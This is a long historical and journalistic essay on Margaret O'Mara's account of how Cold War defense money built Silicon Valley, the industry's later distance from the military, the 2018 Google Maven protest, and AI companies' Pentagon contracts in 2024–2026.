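# Margaret O'Mara on Silicon Valley's defense origins and AI companies' return to military work

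## How defense contracts built Silicon Valley, in O'Mara's account

Silicon Valley, the suburbs south of San Francisco where many of the largest American technology companies are based, grew up during the Cold War on federal money, much of it meant for missiles, spy satellites, radar and the race to the moon. Academic historians have documented this for decades, and the historian Margaret O'Mara has brought this history to general readers. It has new relevance now that AI companies are signing contracts with the US Department of Defense.

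Margaret O'Mara is the Scott and Dorothy Bullitt Chair and Professor of American History at the University of Washington, according to her *Speaking & media* page. In the 1990s she was a policy analyst for Vice President Al Gore, though not on technology. She told Robin Lindley in History News Network's *Investigating Technology and the Remaking of America* that she worked on a program of tax breaks and other help for poor city neighborhoods. She then went to graduate school to study poverty and asked how federal policy had affected regional economies in the 1950s. She found that the biggest influence was military spending, which nobody had designed as economic policy. That finding became *Cities of Knowledge* (2005), which compares Stanford with universities in Philadelphia and Atlanta and stops around 1970. *The Code* (2019), written for a general audience, covers the 1940s to the present.

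### Research grants and missile orders

Before the Second World War, American universities tended to distrust federal money, and Stanford more than most. Its trustees included Herbert Hoover, a critic of the Roosevelt administration. Stanford Magazine's *Exploiting a Wonderful Opportunity* recounts how the university's president, Donald Tresidder, and its dean of engineering, Frederick Terman, clashed at the end of the war over whether Stanford should depend on federal money. Terman had studied under Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research, and he expected the money to keep coming. O'Mara paraphrases his view as "We gotta get in on this action" in Matzko's podcast *Universities Built Silicon Valley*.

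Terman and his allies built up physics and engineering around the fields the military cared about and hired professors away from the Ivy League. In 1946, according to Stanford Engineering's centenary history, government commissions for the entire university came to $127,599. Heppler (2015), in page-referenced reading notes on *Cities of Knowledge*, records that Stanford's income from federal grants and contracts rose from less than $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960. Most of the money came from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, and most went to the School of Engineering. These figures leave out the Stanford Research Institute, the university's contract laboratory. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, puts the institute's military contracts in 1969 at $28.7 million, compared with $16.4 million for the university itself.

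Local companies received defense money as orders. *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich, 2002), a study of the valley's military contractors, describes an early example, Varian Associates, which made microwave tubes for radar. Varian's first major contract, in 1948, was for parts of atomic bomb fuses. In 1951 it became the first tenant of Stanford's new industrial park, where a $1.5 million Pentagon loan paid for its laboratory. By 1963 the park had 42 firms and around 12,000 workers.

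Lockheed was far larger. The aircraft maker moved its missile division to a 275-acre site in Sunnyvale in January 1956, and Heinrich reports that the division grew from 200 employees that year to 25,000 in 1964. The main reason for this growth was Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missile, which brought the division $3.5 billion through 1967. O'Mara calls Stanford and Lockheed "twin magnets" for engineers and says Lockheed remained the valley's biggest employer through the 1980s.

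Lockheed's reason for choosing Sunnyvale is less settled. O'Mara attributes the move to Pentagon policy, which encouraged contractors to spread out their plants so that one Soviet bomb could not destroy everything. Heinrich says the company came primarily for Stanford's electrical engineers, as researchers and as recruits. The explanations are compatible, since dispersal gave Lockheed a reason to build away from its base in Burbank and Stanford gave it a reason to pick this valley. But Heinrich's account attributes more of the move to the university and less to Pentagon planning.

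### Fairchild, from missile parts to a mass market

Fairchild Semiconductor is the clearest case of a military order leading to a civilian product. Eight engineers founded it in 1957 after quitting another local firm. Blank (2010), in *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part 13*, estimates that military systems accounted for 80 percent of its business in the first years. One of those systems was the guidance computer of Minuteman I, an Air Force nuclear missile, which needed transistors that would not fail in flight. According to exhibit notes from the Computer History Museum (2017), a potential reliability problem in that computer prompted Jean Hoerni, one of the eight, to invent the planar process, a way of making flat transistors under a protective layer of oxide. The process also made it practical to put several components on one piece of silicon, forming an integrated circuit, or microchip.

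Fairchild launched its first planar chip, Micrologic, in March 1961. EEJournal points out that this was two months before President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing, so the Apollo program did not create the chip. NASA and the Air Force were the early buyers. A chip cost $32 in 1961, and the federal government bought every integrated circuit produced in 1962. The Apollo guidance computer was the first production computer designed to use integrated circuits, and the Air Force then chose them for Minuteman II. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) reports that Fairchild shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo in 1964.

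Orders on that scale let Fairchild spread its costs over long production runs. Steady runs also helped quality, because engineers cannot monitor a line reliably if it keeps stopping and starting. The company introduced internal visual inspections for Apollo, and one of its sales managers, Gordon Russell, later said the program had taught it a lot about reliability. By May 1964 the trade magazine Electronics (1964) was covering a price war among American chipmakers, including Fairchild. FedTech quotes the writer Fred Kaplan as saying that a chip cost $1.25 by 1971. Civilian buyers arrived as the price fell, and the government's share of integrated circuit sales dropped to 72 percent in 1965 and 37 percent in 1968. In the 1970s the semiconductor industry as a whole made only about a tenth of its sales to the military.

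These figures fit O'Mara's account closely. In an interview with Good Authority, she called NASA the most important early customer for the valley's start-ups and said its demand lowered prices enough to make chips commercially viable. She reasonably counts the space race as a Cold War program, but NASA is a civilian agency, so defense contracts in the strict sense account for only part of the early demand for chips.

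Fairchild's path was also unusual. Varian was making 65 percent of its sales to the military when the Pentagon cut its purchases of microwave tubes in 1963, and it lost $1 million the next year. It tried medical instruments and chipmaking equipment, did badly, and went back to the military for 60 percent of its sales. Lockheed knew how to build spy satellites but was poorly prepared to sell commercial ones. Heinrich adds that the Pentagon often stopped companies from commercializing sensitive technology. Defense money produced a civilian industry where ordinary customers wanted much the same part as the Air Force in far larger numbers, but elsewhere it mostly produced defense contractors.

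### A state that pays and a state that runs things

O'Mara puts less weight on how much money Washington spent than on how it spent it. The government paid private companies and universities to do the work, rather than running the electronics industry itself with state laboratories and officials choosing the products. The companies and universities competed for the work, hired whom they liked and kept much of what they learned. *Cities of Knowledge* explains this as a way to meet the Cold War's demand for a strong state when American voters and politicians wanted a weak one. She calls the result "strong-state-as-weak-state". Dwight Eisenhower had argued for something like it in a postwar memorandum, which she quotes, asking that scientists and industrialists have "the greatest possible freedom to carry out their research".

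O'Mara compares the arrangement to a sandbox in Literary Hub's podcast conversation *Margaret O'Mara*. The government builds the box and pours in the sand, and then academics and business people build what they want, with room to fail and try again. She contrasts this with countries that have tried to build their own Silicon Valley from the top down, which she says got research parks without the start-up culture.

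The distinction works well for university grants and chips, but less well for Lockheed, the biggest recipient. By the late 1960s Lockheed was the Navy's only supplier of strategic missiles and no longer had to compete for the contracts. About half its revenue came from programs so secret that the government did not acknowledge them. Lockheed was a private company, but it was hardly at arm's length from the government. The competition for research money was not very open either. According to O'Mara's own figures, in Heppler's notes, only about a hundred of the country's two thousand colleges and universities took part in federal research programs by 1963, and California institutions received 28.6 percent of that year's $1.5 billion.

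The same route helps explain how founders could later believe they had managed without the state. An engineer at a parts supplier was paid by a private company, which sold to a prime contractor such as Lockheed, which held the military contract. O'Mara told Literary Hub that this kind of spending left many people in the industry unaware of how much government money supported their work. Secrecy also made the spending harder to see, since no magazine could put Lockheed's missile research on its cover. After Vietnam, cuts in military spending left younger founders with less of it to notice.

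Heinrich gives examples of the belief. A venture capitalist who had worked in the valley since 1963 told the New York Times in 2000, "I don't think government ever had a role in it." In 1991, when AMD was the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits, a spokesperson for the chipmaker worried about publicity that would make it look like a major part of the military-industrial complex.

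Ignorance is only part of the explanation. The historian W. Patrick McCray, reviewing O'Mara's *The Code* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, draws a harsher lesson from her material. By the mid-1960s, executives such as David Packard, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, were giving speeches in praise of free enterprise while their industry took lavish federal contracts. McCray calls this willful, which seems right for the men at the top, since Packard can hardly have been unaware of who his customers were. O'Mara's gentler explanation fits their employees and the next generation.

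### What DARPA paid for at Google

People who make this argument often add a more recent example, the partly true but exaggerated claim that DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds long-range research, helped start Google.

In 1994 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, made the first six awards of its Digital Libraries Initiative. One went to the Stanford Integrated Digital Library Project, in an award that History of Information's *The NSF Digital Libraries Initiative* dates to September 1. DARPA, NASA and several companies also contributed to the agreement. The project aimed to create a "virtual" library that would give users uniform access to many separate online collections. According to Curious Cat Links' *Innovation and Google* (2005), the initiative paid Larry Page as a graduate researcher, while Sergey Brin had an NSF graduate fellowship. The initiative also paid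 for equipment on which the two built their prototype. AAU's *Investments in Basic Research Today*, a leaflet from an association of research universities, puts the grant at $4.5 million and says part of it supported both men.

The agencies had not commissioned a search engine. Page combined his method of analyzing the links that point to a website with Brin's web crawler, and Stanford Magazine's *Net Assets* says their joint work then moved under the library project. DSHR's Blog (2024) gives the computer engineer Andy Bechtolsheim much of the credit for persuading Page and Brin to turn the search engine into a business.

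DARPA shared the cost of a civilian-led university project that employed one founder and helped equip the prototype. The money went to Stanford before the company existed. O'Mara's claim about the agency is broader and easier to defend. She told Good Authority that DARPA became, and remains, the major source of funding for leading computer science departments such as Stanford's. She told Matzko that in computing, the university's greatest product has perhaps been its graduates, more than anything its laboratories invented.

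### Culture, manufacturing and venture capital

Boston's history suggests that defense money alone doesn't explain Silicon Valley's rise. Boston had MIT, Harvard, the military contractor Raytheon and, for a long time, most of the computer industry. By the end of the Cold War it depended on defense more than the Bay Area did, and it fell behind.

AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage*, probably the best-known study of Silicon Valley and Boston, attributes the valley's greater success to its business culture and networks of specialized firms. O'Mara accepts much of this. She told History News Network that Boston's technology industry did not renew itself after its minicomputer makers collapsed, and that culture partly explains why the valley's did. She also points to a California rule, dating to the nineteenth century and unrelated to technology, against enforcing contracts that bar employees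 from joining a competitor. The rule happened to let engineers carry ideas from firm to firm.

*Cities of Knowledge* makes a similar concession through its choice of cases, which suggest that federal money was an opportunity several places had and Stanford used unusually well. The University of Pennsylvania and Georgia Tech operated under the same federal policies as Stanford but did not get the same result. Stanford had a huge amount of undeveloped land, wealthy and racially homogeneous suburbs around it, and administrators who were free to rearrange the place. Penn's neighbors resisted urban renewal, and the state university system constrained Georgia Tech.

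Manufacturing skill may also help explain the valley's rise. O'Mara acknowledges that the valley had firms making radio equipment and electronic instruments before the war, and Christophe Lécuyer has traced its engineering culture back to 1930. Tom Kalil, who worked on technology policy in the Clinton White House, said at a 2019 appearance with O'Mara that companies still had to turn inventions into good products and put in their own resources (Hackford 2019, *The Valley and the “Swamp”*). But Heinrich argues that part of this skill came from military work. Admirers of the valley usually credit small-batch, custom production to its commercial firms, but he argues that it took shape among military suppliers because American strategy relied on small numbers of very advanced weapons. He does not, however, regard the region's economy as a byproduct of the Cold War.

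Venture capital has the weakest claim as an original cause, mainly because it came late. O'Mara says that investment money stayed centered on the East Coast until the 1980s, by which time Lockheed had been in Sunnyvale for a generation. She gives investors a large role in what came next, because they found managers for companies whose founders were in their early twenties and connected each new firm to the older ones. The federal government also helped fund venture investment. McCray highlights her account of a small-business law that Lyndon Johnson helped pass as a senator, under which the government put in three dollars for every dollar an investment firm raised.

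McCray mainly objects to O'Mara's favorite image of the valley, an "entrepreneurial Galapagos" where odd species of law firm and investor evolved in isolation. He argues that the valley was never isolated. The company that Fairchild's founders left was part of a Pasadena firm, IBM ran its San Jose outpost from New York, and the valley depended on federal money, which is the thesis of O'Mara's own book. He is right about the money, but in her interviews O'Mara mostly uses isolation to mean distance and daily life. She describes a small place far from the capitals of government and finance, where the restaurants stopped serving by 8:30 and everyone knew everyone else. Such a town could develop its own way of doing business while living on federal contracts.

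## Why technology companies kept their distance from the military after Vietnam

For decades after the Vietnam War, many technology companies and their staff avoided military work for several reasons, which people often conflate. The Pentagon had less money to spend, commercial customers multiplied until most companies could do without military orders, and some engineers and students thought the work was wrong. These reasons affect whether a company returns when the Pentagon starts spending again. A company that left because the budget shrank will probably return when the budget grows, and one that found better customers will return when defense looks like the better market. A company whose staff object on principle may not return at all.

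O'Mara mostly stresses economic reasons. In Odd Lots' *Margaret O’Mara on Downturns in Silicon Valley*, a podcast interview from November 2022, she says that at the end of the 1960s the stock market was cooling and the defense spending behind almost all of the valley's economy was contracting. She adds only afterward that the war was deeply unpopular. She told the Hoover Institution in 2023 that the valley was "almost entirely a defense economy" for its first 20 years and changed with the Vietnam drawdown. She also writes and talks about the protesters, but mainly about how they came to see computers, and she says little about anyone turning down a contract.

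### From campus protest to the consumer internet

Commercial customers were already drawing chipmakers away from military work before the defense budget fell. The government's share of integrated circuit sales dropped by about half between 1965 and 1968, as the war escalated. O'Mara told the Hoover Institution that chipmakers such as Fairchild were moving production to East Asia as early as 1963, looking for cheaper labor and a product they could sell outside defense. The shift started too early for campus opinion or budget cuts to explain it.

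O'Mara told Odd Lots that many students at Berkeley and Stanford realized only in the late 1960s that defense money funded their work in the computer labs, and that this was part of why they joined the campus protests. They believed the military had taken control of technology and was using it for ends they opposed. In *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, Fang adds that, according to the media historian Fred Turner, activists also feared that command-and-control systems built for foreign enemies would end up being used on Americans.

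In 1970 Stanford put some distance between itself and military research by separating from the Stanford Research Institute. The institute continued independently and later became SRI International.

History News Network's *Silicon Valley Was and Is The Child of the Military-Industrial Complex*, an extract from an essay in The Drift, links the technology industry's first major bust to President Nixon's defense cuts in the early 1970s. Lockheed laid off thousands of people, and O'Mara recalls that the local press took this to mean the valley's boom was over. Venture capitalists could not raise funds. The Nixon White House also wanted the industry to depend less on the military, so some of the distance was government policy. According to O'Mara, officials there thought defense dominated American technology too much and wanted private companies to find commercial uses for it.

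The personal computer came out of these years. In 1975 hobbyists including Lee Felsenstein, an antiwar engineer, and Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, began meeting as the Homebrew Computer Club to experiment with small machines. In a video for Big Think, O'Mara says their generation had grown up seeing computers as large, ominous things owned by corporations and the government. They wanted a tool for communication and empowerment instead of "a maker of war". She adds that not all of them were hippies and many were fairly straight-laced. But in a line from *The Code* quoted by Kirkus Reviews, O'Mara says many of the counterculture's computer enthusiasts were in Northern California in the first place because it was "such a hub of Cold War science".

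Principle and business are hard to separate here, because a company selling computers to households had little need for Pentagon contracts anyway. O'Mara told Good Authority that in 1986 the Texas businessman Ross Perot rescued NeXT, the computer company Steve Jobs had started after leaving Apple, and then kept pestering Jobs to take defense contracts. The partnership did not last, partly for that reason. Jobs may have disliked military work itself or just the Pentagon as a customer.

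Military spending was rising again in the Reagan years, which O'Mara calls "a bit of crescendo". After Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield in space, the Pentagon put more money into research on microelectronics, self-driving vehicles and artificial intelligence. Military work grew again less than a decade after the Vietnam War ended, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the war turned the industry against the military.

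Defense spending shrank again when the Cold War ended. O'Mara says the cuts helped push California into a small recession in the early 1990s, when personal computer sales had also leveled off. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), the Pentagon invited about two dozen defense executives to a dinner in the fall of 1993 that became known as "the Last Supper". Defense Secretary Les Aspin told them the industry had to consolidate to survive, and Fang reports that the number of large defense contractors has since fallen from more than 50 to five.

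The commercial internet arrived a couple of years later and gave Silicon Valley something else to sell. Sharon Weinberger, who edits the Bulletin, argues in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Silicon Valley was never pacifist; it just followed the customers* (2026) that markets explain the distance from the Pentagon far better than politics does. The Pentagon could offer nothing comparable to the worldwide consumer market that companies such as Apple and HP were selling to, or to the more than a billion people in China they hoped to reach in the 2000s.

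Tiku and Dwoskin's *How Silicon Valley learned to love America, drones and glory* (2024) summarizes *The Code* as saying that military ties dwindled during the internet era and slowly resumed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If that is right, the widest gap between technology companies and the military opened about 20 years after Vietnam, so "post-Vietnam" describes the change in opinion much better than the change in business. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) says that many companies rushed into the "war on terror" and then backed away again as the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq went badly.

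### Companies that kept working for the Pentagon

Lockheed is the clearest exception. It built missiles and satellites, and through the 1980s it was the largest employer in Silicon Valley, which was also the home of the personal computer. O'Mara doesn't find this especially strange. She told Odd Lots that hippie culture and defense culture have "always had that weird juxtaposition", and indirect funding let people in one culture ignore the other.

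Many companies better known for civilian products also kept selling to the government. AMD was still a leading supplier of military chips in 1991, and according to Fang, Intel and Oracle kept profiting from defense work into this century. Malcomson mentions in *Why Silicon Valley Shouldn't Work With the Pentagon* (2018) that Amazon beat IBM in 2013 for a contract to host the intelligence agencies' data, and that Microsoft was marketing a secret-level version of its cloud service to the Pentagon. O'Mara told Good Authority in 2019 that the relationship with government "never, ever disappeared", and that defense and national security contracts were still a major source of revenue for large technology companies.

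In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing how the agency collected data from technology companies. Some firms obscured their government ties afterward, according to a news report quoted by OODA Loop. The New Republic says the ties changed little, and notes that executives such as Eric Schmidt still sat on Pentagon advisory boards. The industry had also long described itself as independent. In 1996 Steve Jobs told the Clinton White House that "Silicon Valley doesn't traditionally look for handouts," a remark from *The Code* that McCray quotes in his review for the Los Angeles Review of Books.

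Palantir, a data analysis company that Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded in 2003, is a different kind of exception because it wanted military customers from the start. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, was an early backer. In 2016 Palantir sued to make the Army consider Palantir's software, arguing that the Army had failed to look at commercial options. Palantir won, according to San Jose Inside's *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

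The Army was the reluctant party in that dispute, and other start-ups had similar trouble. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to speed up the military's use of new technology, but start-ups said the contracting process made it unworkable. Carter admitted the next year that the Pentagon was not as "agile as the people we wanted to connect to". Along with budgets, markets and morals, slow purchasing was a reason companies stayed away, including some that had no objection to the work.

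The best evidence of a real break comes from investors. In 2014 Thiel asked Trae Stephens, a partner at his firm Founders Fund, to look for companies whose technology could protect American interests and be sold to the Pentagon. Stephens says he found only one in three years. Founders Fund had a "vice clause" that ruled out investing in weapons, and Weinberger notes that it dropped the wording only shortly before backing Anduril, a weapons start-up founded in 2017. This evidence somewhat weakens her argument, since investors who simply followed the customers would hardly have needed a rule against weapons. The people whose money the fund managed may have wanted the rule, but that would still be an objection to the work.

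Start-ups and their investors took a break from military work, probably from the 1990s until the mid-2010s. Lockheed and the big suppliers of chips, databases and cloud services never stopped. Their military business rose and fell with the defense budget, and most of the public saw little of it.

### The protest against Project Maven

Google was a consumer internet company. San Jose Inside describes how such companies, which promised to connect the world, attracted a largely liberal workforce that opposed working with the defense establishment. The valley's turn to consumer markets therefore left some of its richest companies with many employees who were likely to object if military work returned.

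In 2017, Google signed a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage that human analysts would otherwise have to watch. Nolan (2026) describes this analysis as part of the process of choosing targets, and Scientific American's *How Google Could Help End War* says the program sought to make drones and other systems better at identifying targets. Google engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, according to an account published by the AI Now Institute. Many engineers feared that the military would use the software to single out people to kill.

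Employees then sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter that became public in April 2018. More than 3,000 had signed it by the time Cavanaugh, an Army major, wrote a reply. The usual figure is more than 4,000, but Tarnoff, who interviewed one of the organizers, puts the final count at nearly 5,000. He also says dozens of people resigned, though Nolan says several.

The signers began by saying they believed that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked the company to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. The signers warned, too, that the contract would damage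 Google's brand and make it harder to compete for talent.

Cavanaugh argued that Silicon Valley and the military had common interests, and that leading technology companies would be drawn into the world's conflicts whether they liked it or not. Jeff Bezos was blunter that fall, telling an audience in San Francisco that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon, "this country is in trouble". GZERO Media's *TECH IN THE TRENCHES* suggests that he could say this more freely because many of Amazon's employees worked in warehouses and might be more open to military work than Google's engineers.

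In June 2018, Google's management announced that it would not seek another Maven contract, and it later withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google kept that commitment until 2025.

The employees won a good deal, but less than they had asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of canceling it, and a ban on technology whose main purpose is to injure people is much narrower than a ban on warfare technology. Under the narrower ban, a company could still sell the military office software or data storage, and could argue about whether the ban covered image analysis. Nolan says the protest made Google wary of any defense work. Fang says Google quietly resumed military work, and cites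 its 2021 agreement to provide cloud computing to the Israeli military.

### What O'Mara wrote about the protests

*Essays, articles, & op-eds*, a list on O'Mara's website, dates her New York Times essay "Silicon Valley Can't Escape the Business of War" to October 2018. In *The tech talent is rumbling in Silicon Valley* (2019), a Los Angeles Times op-ed published on January 2, she calls the new activism among tech workers "a promising and exciting development".

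The op-ed is more about labor than war. O'Mara mentions "controversial defense contracts" as one of several grievances, along with unequal pay and promotion and the treatment of contractors and part-time staff. She doesn't name Maven or bring up Vietnam. In her account, the activism grew partly out of inequalities that had been building for decades behind the valley's relaxed office culture, and partly out of the industry's move from the edge of American capitalism to its center, where its old habits no longer worked.

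O'Mara also blurs two campaigns. She opens with the walkout of some 20,000 Google employees in November 2018 and says the workers who mobilized that month were questioning defense contracts, among other things. But the Maven letter was written that spring. Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, says the walkout was a response to news that Google had protected Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, and given him a $90 million exit package despite allegations of sexual harassment. Many of those who walked out may also have opposed military work, but we can't tell how many from the size of the walkout.

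In 2019, a reporter interviewing O'Mara for the technology news site The Information introduced *The Code* by contrasting the workers' demands with the industry's debt to defense money. In her op-ed, O'Mara does not suggest that the valley's past makes the protesters naive or obliges them to accept military contracts.

O'Mara's main argument is that technology employees have bargaining power. Companies compete fiercely for skilled people and need to keep them, so she thought sustained activism might change the industry's direction more than lawmakers or customers could. Google's retreat a few months earlier supports her argument, and the employees' warning about talent in their letter shows that they understood their position. They had much more bargaining power than engineers did around 1970, when Lockheed was laying off thousands of them.

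## AI companies' new Pentagon contracts and what O'Mara says about them

Several AI companies dropped their written rules against military uses of their technology between January 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI was the first. In January 2024 it deleted a ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" from its policy page, according to Sheera Frenkel's August 2025 New York Times article, which San Jose Inside reprinted. Meta opened its Llama AI models to defense users in November 2024, and Google gave up its 2018 pledge on weapons in February 2025.

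Tech Policy Press' *Booming Military Spending on AI Is a Windfall for Tech* connects the change to Donald Trump's return to office. That can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI changed its policy ten months before he won the election. His victory may have sped up the change. Within six weeks of it, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had announced partnerships with defense technology companies such as Palantir and Anduril. Some of the talks probably began before the election, though, because six weeks is a short time to negotiate a partnership.

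OpenAI's deal with Anduril was for AI systems that defend against drones. In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they would develop virtual reality devices for training soldiers.

### Commissions and contracts

In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a new reserve unit that advises it on new technology: Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. An Army spokesman told Frenkel that the Army had called Sankar about the unit and that he had recommended the other three. In 2016, Palantir had to sue the Army to have its software considered. Axios reports that planning for the unit began before Trump's second term.

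The Pentagon also gave OpenAI a contract that month, worth up to $200 million, to develop AI prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning combat and office work. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI got deals of the same size that year. According to Reason magazine, the aim was to integrate the companies' systems with military databases.

Much of the AI the military uses is close to what anyone can buy. Reason cites an official who told CNN that the chatbots at US Special Operations Command are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". In her book *Valley of Death*, which Reason reviewed in October 2026, Sharon Weinberger says the military will most likely use AI models to identify potential targets.

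Anthropic's models were the first on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). After the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on how the models could be used, its technology chief, Emil Michael, reached a deal with OpenAI, brought in xAI and pursued Google. He said he wanted to give all of them "the same exact terms because I need redundancy" (Fortune, 2026).

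Google agreed to a deal in the spring of 2026, which the Pentagon announced together with those of OpenAI, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and a newer company, Reflection. All eight would provide services in classified settings and allow "lawful operational use" of their technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. On its face, that wording lets the military use the technology in any lawful way, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it. Toh and Mullins say only that the new deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control.

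The companies and the Pentagon have published few details. OpenAI has said its technology will not be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Outsiders would need to see the contract to tell how that promise fits with the Pentagon's wording.

### Small sums in a trillion-dollar budget

The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine leading AI companies in the last fiscal year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That is about 0.6 percent of a defense budget of nearly $1 trillion. The four contracts from 2025 are worth up to $800 million in total, less than a tenth of one percent of one year's budget. By comparison, the five largest defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin, together receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract spending.

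Even the $5.8 billion probably overstates what the Pentagon spends on AI models. It covers the companies' defense work in general, and the Bulletin included some companies because they own large stakes in firms that won awards. But the contracts allow much more spending than the Pentagon has committed so far.

Investors are betting that the spending will grow. PitchBook, a financial data company, estimates that venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. Such estimates depend on which companies are counted. For 2024, McKinsey's figure is $31 billion, while Crunchbase data that Fang cites put investment in American defense start-ups at around $3 billion. Palantir's share price is the most extreme example of investors' optimism. In August 2025 the company was worth more than $375 billion, more than Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman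 and General Dynamics combined. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, has traced at least $1.4 billion in Pentagon payments to Palantir since 2008, a tiny fraction of that value, though the company also has other customers.

The Pentagon also buys faster than it did when its slow purchasing deterred start-ups. It makes more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many standard contracting rules and which NASA first used in the 1950s to compete with the Soviet Union. The number of these agreements rose from about 1,700 in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software.

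The difference in speed can be large for suppliers. Skydio, a drone maker, waited three years for its first Army contract but got a new one in less than a month in 2025. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some use of these agreements, warned the Bulletin that they also make corruption easier. He said a badly written one can leave the government with little power over a contractor that performs poorly.

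### O'Mara on competition and haste

In her clearest comment on AI companies' military work, a single sentence in Frenkel's article, O'Mara says that Silicon Valley companies are "hyper competitive" and that in their drive to get into defense "there isn't a lot of pausing to think".

Frenkel does not report the question O'Mara was answering. She places the quotation after a passage about executives and engineers who worry that they will have little control over autonomous drones and AI weapons once the military has them. Engineers at Google and Meta told Frenkel about debates over whether such weapons would kill more people than traditional ones. After that passage, O'Mara's sentence can easily read as a warning about deaths, but her words are about competition and how little time it leaves for thought.

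Directly after O'Mara's quotation in the article, Frenkel describes the valley's militarization as "in many ways a return to the region's roots". The statement is Frenkel's own, though it sounds like O'Mara.

O'Mara argues that a company afraid of losing a new market to its rivals will decide quickly and may not work out what it is agreeing to. Someone who strongly supports military AI could believe this. Unlike the Google employees in 2018, O'Mara does not say that the companies should refuse the work. She also doesn't say that they would refuse it if they thought for longer, or predict a disaster.

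Frenkel's reporting gives her some support. In a 2025 KQED radio interview, *‘We Have To, and Are Proud To’*, Frenkel said senior executives at Meta and Google had told her they were jealous of Palantir's government contracts and wished they had got in sooner. Michael's plan to have several suppliers on identical terms adds to the pressure, because a company that argues about the terms knows others are available.

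Google's history fits her comment less well. The company kept its weapons pledge for almost seven years and published reasons for dropping it, so it is unlikely to have acted on impulse. It then moved much faster, reaching an agreement on classified use little more than a year after dropping the pledge.

In September 2026, CNN reported an incident, which Reason retells, in which an official at Special Operations Command used a chatbot to help write a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The US military nearly attacked the ship before it realized that the chatbot's output had misled the official. The incident shows what hasty adoption can lead to, though the haste was the military's and isn't evidence that the suppliers had failed to think. It also shows how much can depend on a product that started out as a consumer chatbot.

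In 2019 O'Mara had expected employees to restrain the industry, but by 2025 they had lost some of their bargaining power. Frenkel told KQED that many engineers had doubts about military work but kept quiet because years of layoffs had made them fear for their jobs. In 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and about a hundred at OpenAI did sign an open letter asking their leaders not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Both companies signed classified agreements that spring anyway. Google had backed down within months of the earlier Maven letter, which had several times as many signatures.

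### Her other interviews in 2025 and 2026

Most of O'Mara's other recent interviews are about different subjects. In April 2025, in KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2*, the host Morgan Sung asked her which label best suited the technology billionaires around Trump. O'Mara was wary of "techno-fascism" because she thought the movement was too hostile to bureaucracy for the term to fit. She came closest to discussing weapons when she cited the V-2 rocket as an example of how authoritarian governments favor technologists.

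When Sung asked whether the valley's turn to the right was purely a business matter, O'Mara said it was "both business and ideology, and it's all bound up together". She described billionaires who felt they had built wonderful products and got only regulation and rebellious employees in return. She was talking about party politics, but the same resentment would make executives less willing to give in to a staff petition about military contracts.

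That month The Economist published *Peter Thiel doubles down on patriotism in the Trump era* (2025), which O'Mara lists among her press appearances. The article covers the new closeness between venture capital and the government and opens with Thiel's admiration for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

In May 2025, O'Mara discussed the government's part in Silicon Valley's early growth on the unSILOed Podcast episode *Beyond The Myth of Silicon Valley's Origins*. She repeated her point that Stanford's graduates have mattered more to computing than its laboratories. Two months later, she discussed whether AI resembles electricity in KUOW's *Is AI the new electricity?*. In *Seattle and San Francisco*, Bishop (2026) introduces a live podcast recording about the technology industry's quarrels with those two cities and what the AI boom means for them.

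O'Mara's own list of selected media appearances runs to November 2025 and does not include Frenkel's article. Military AI is evidently a small part of what journalists ask her about, and one quoted sentence is weak evidence that she has a settled view of the contracts.

### The reasons executives give

Executives say they changed their minds because the world changed. Frenkel considers the war in Ukraine the main reason. Drones and AI targeting systems became important there, and executives concluded that the US military was not ready for that kind of war and would need their engineers to prepare for it.

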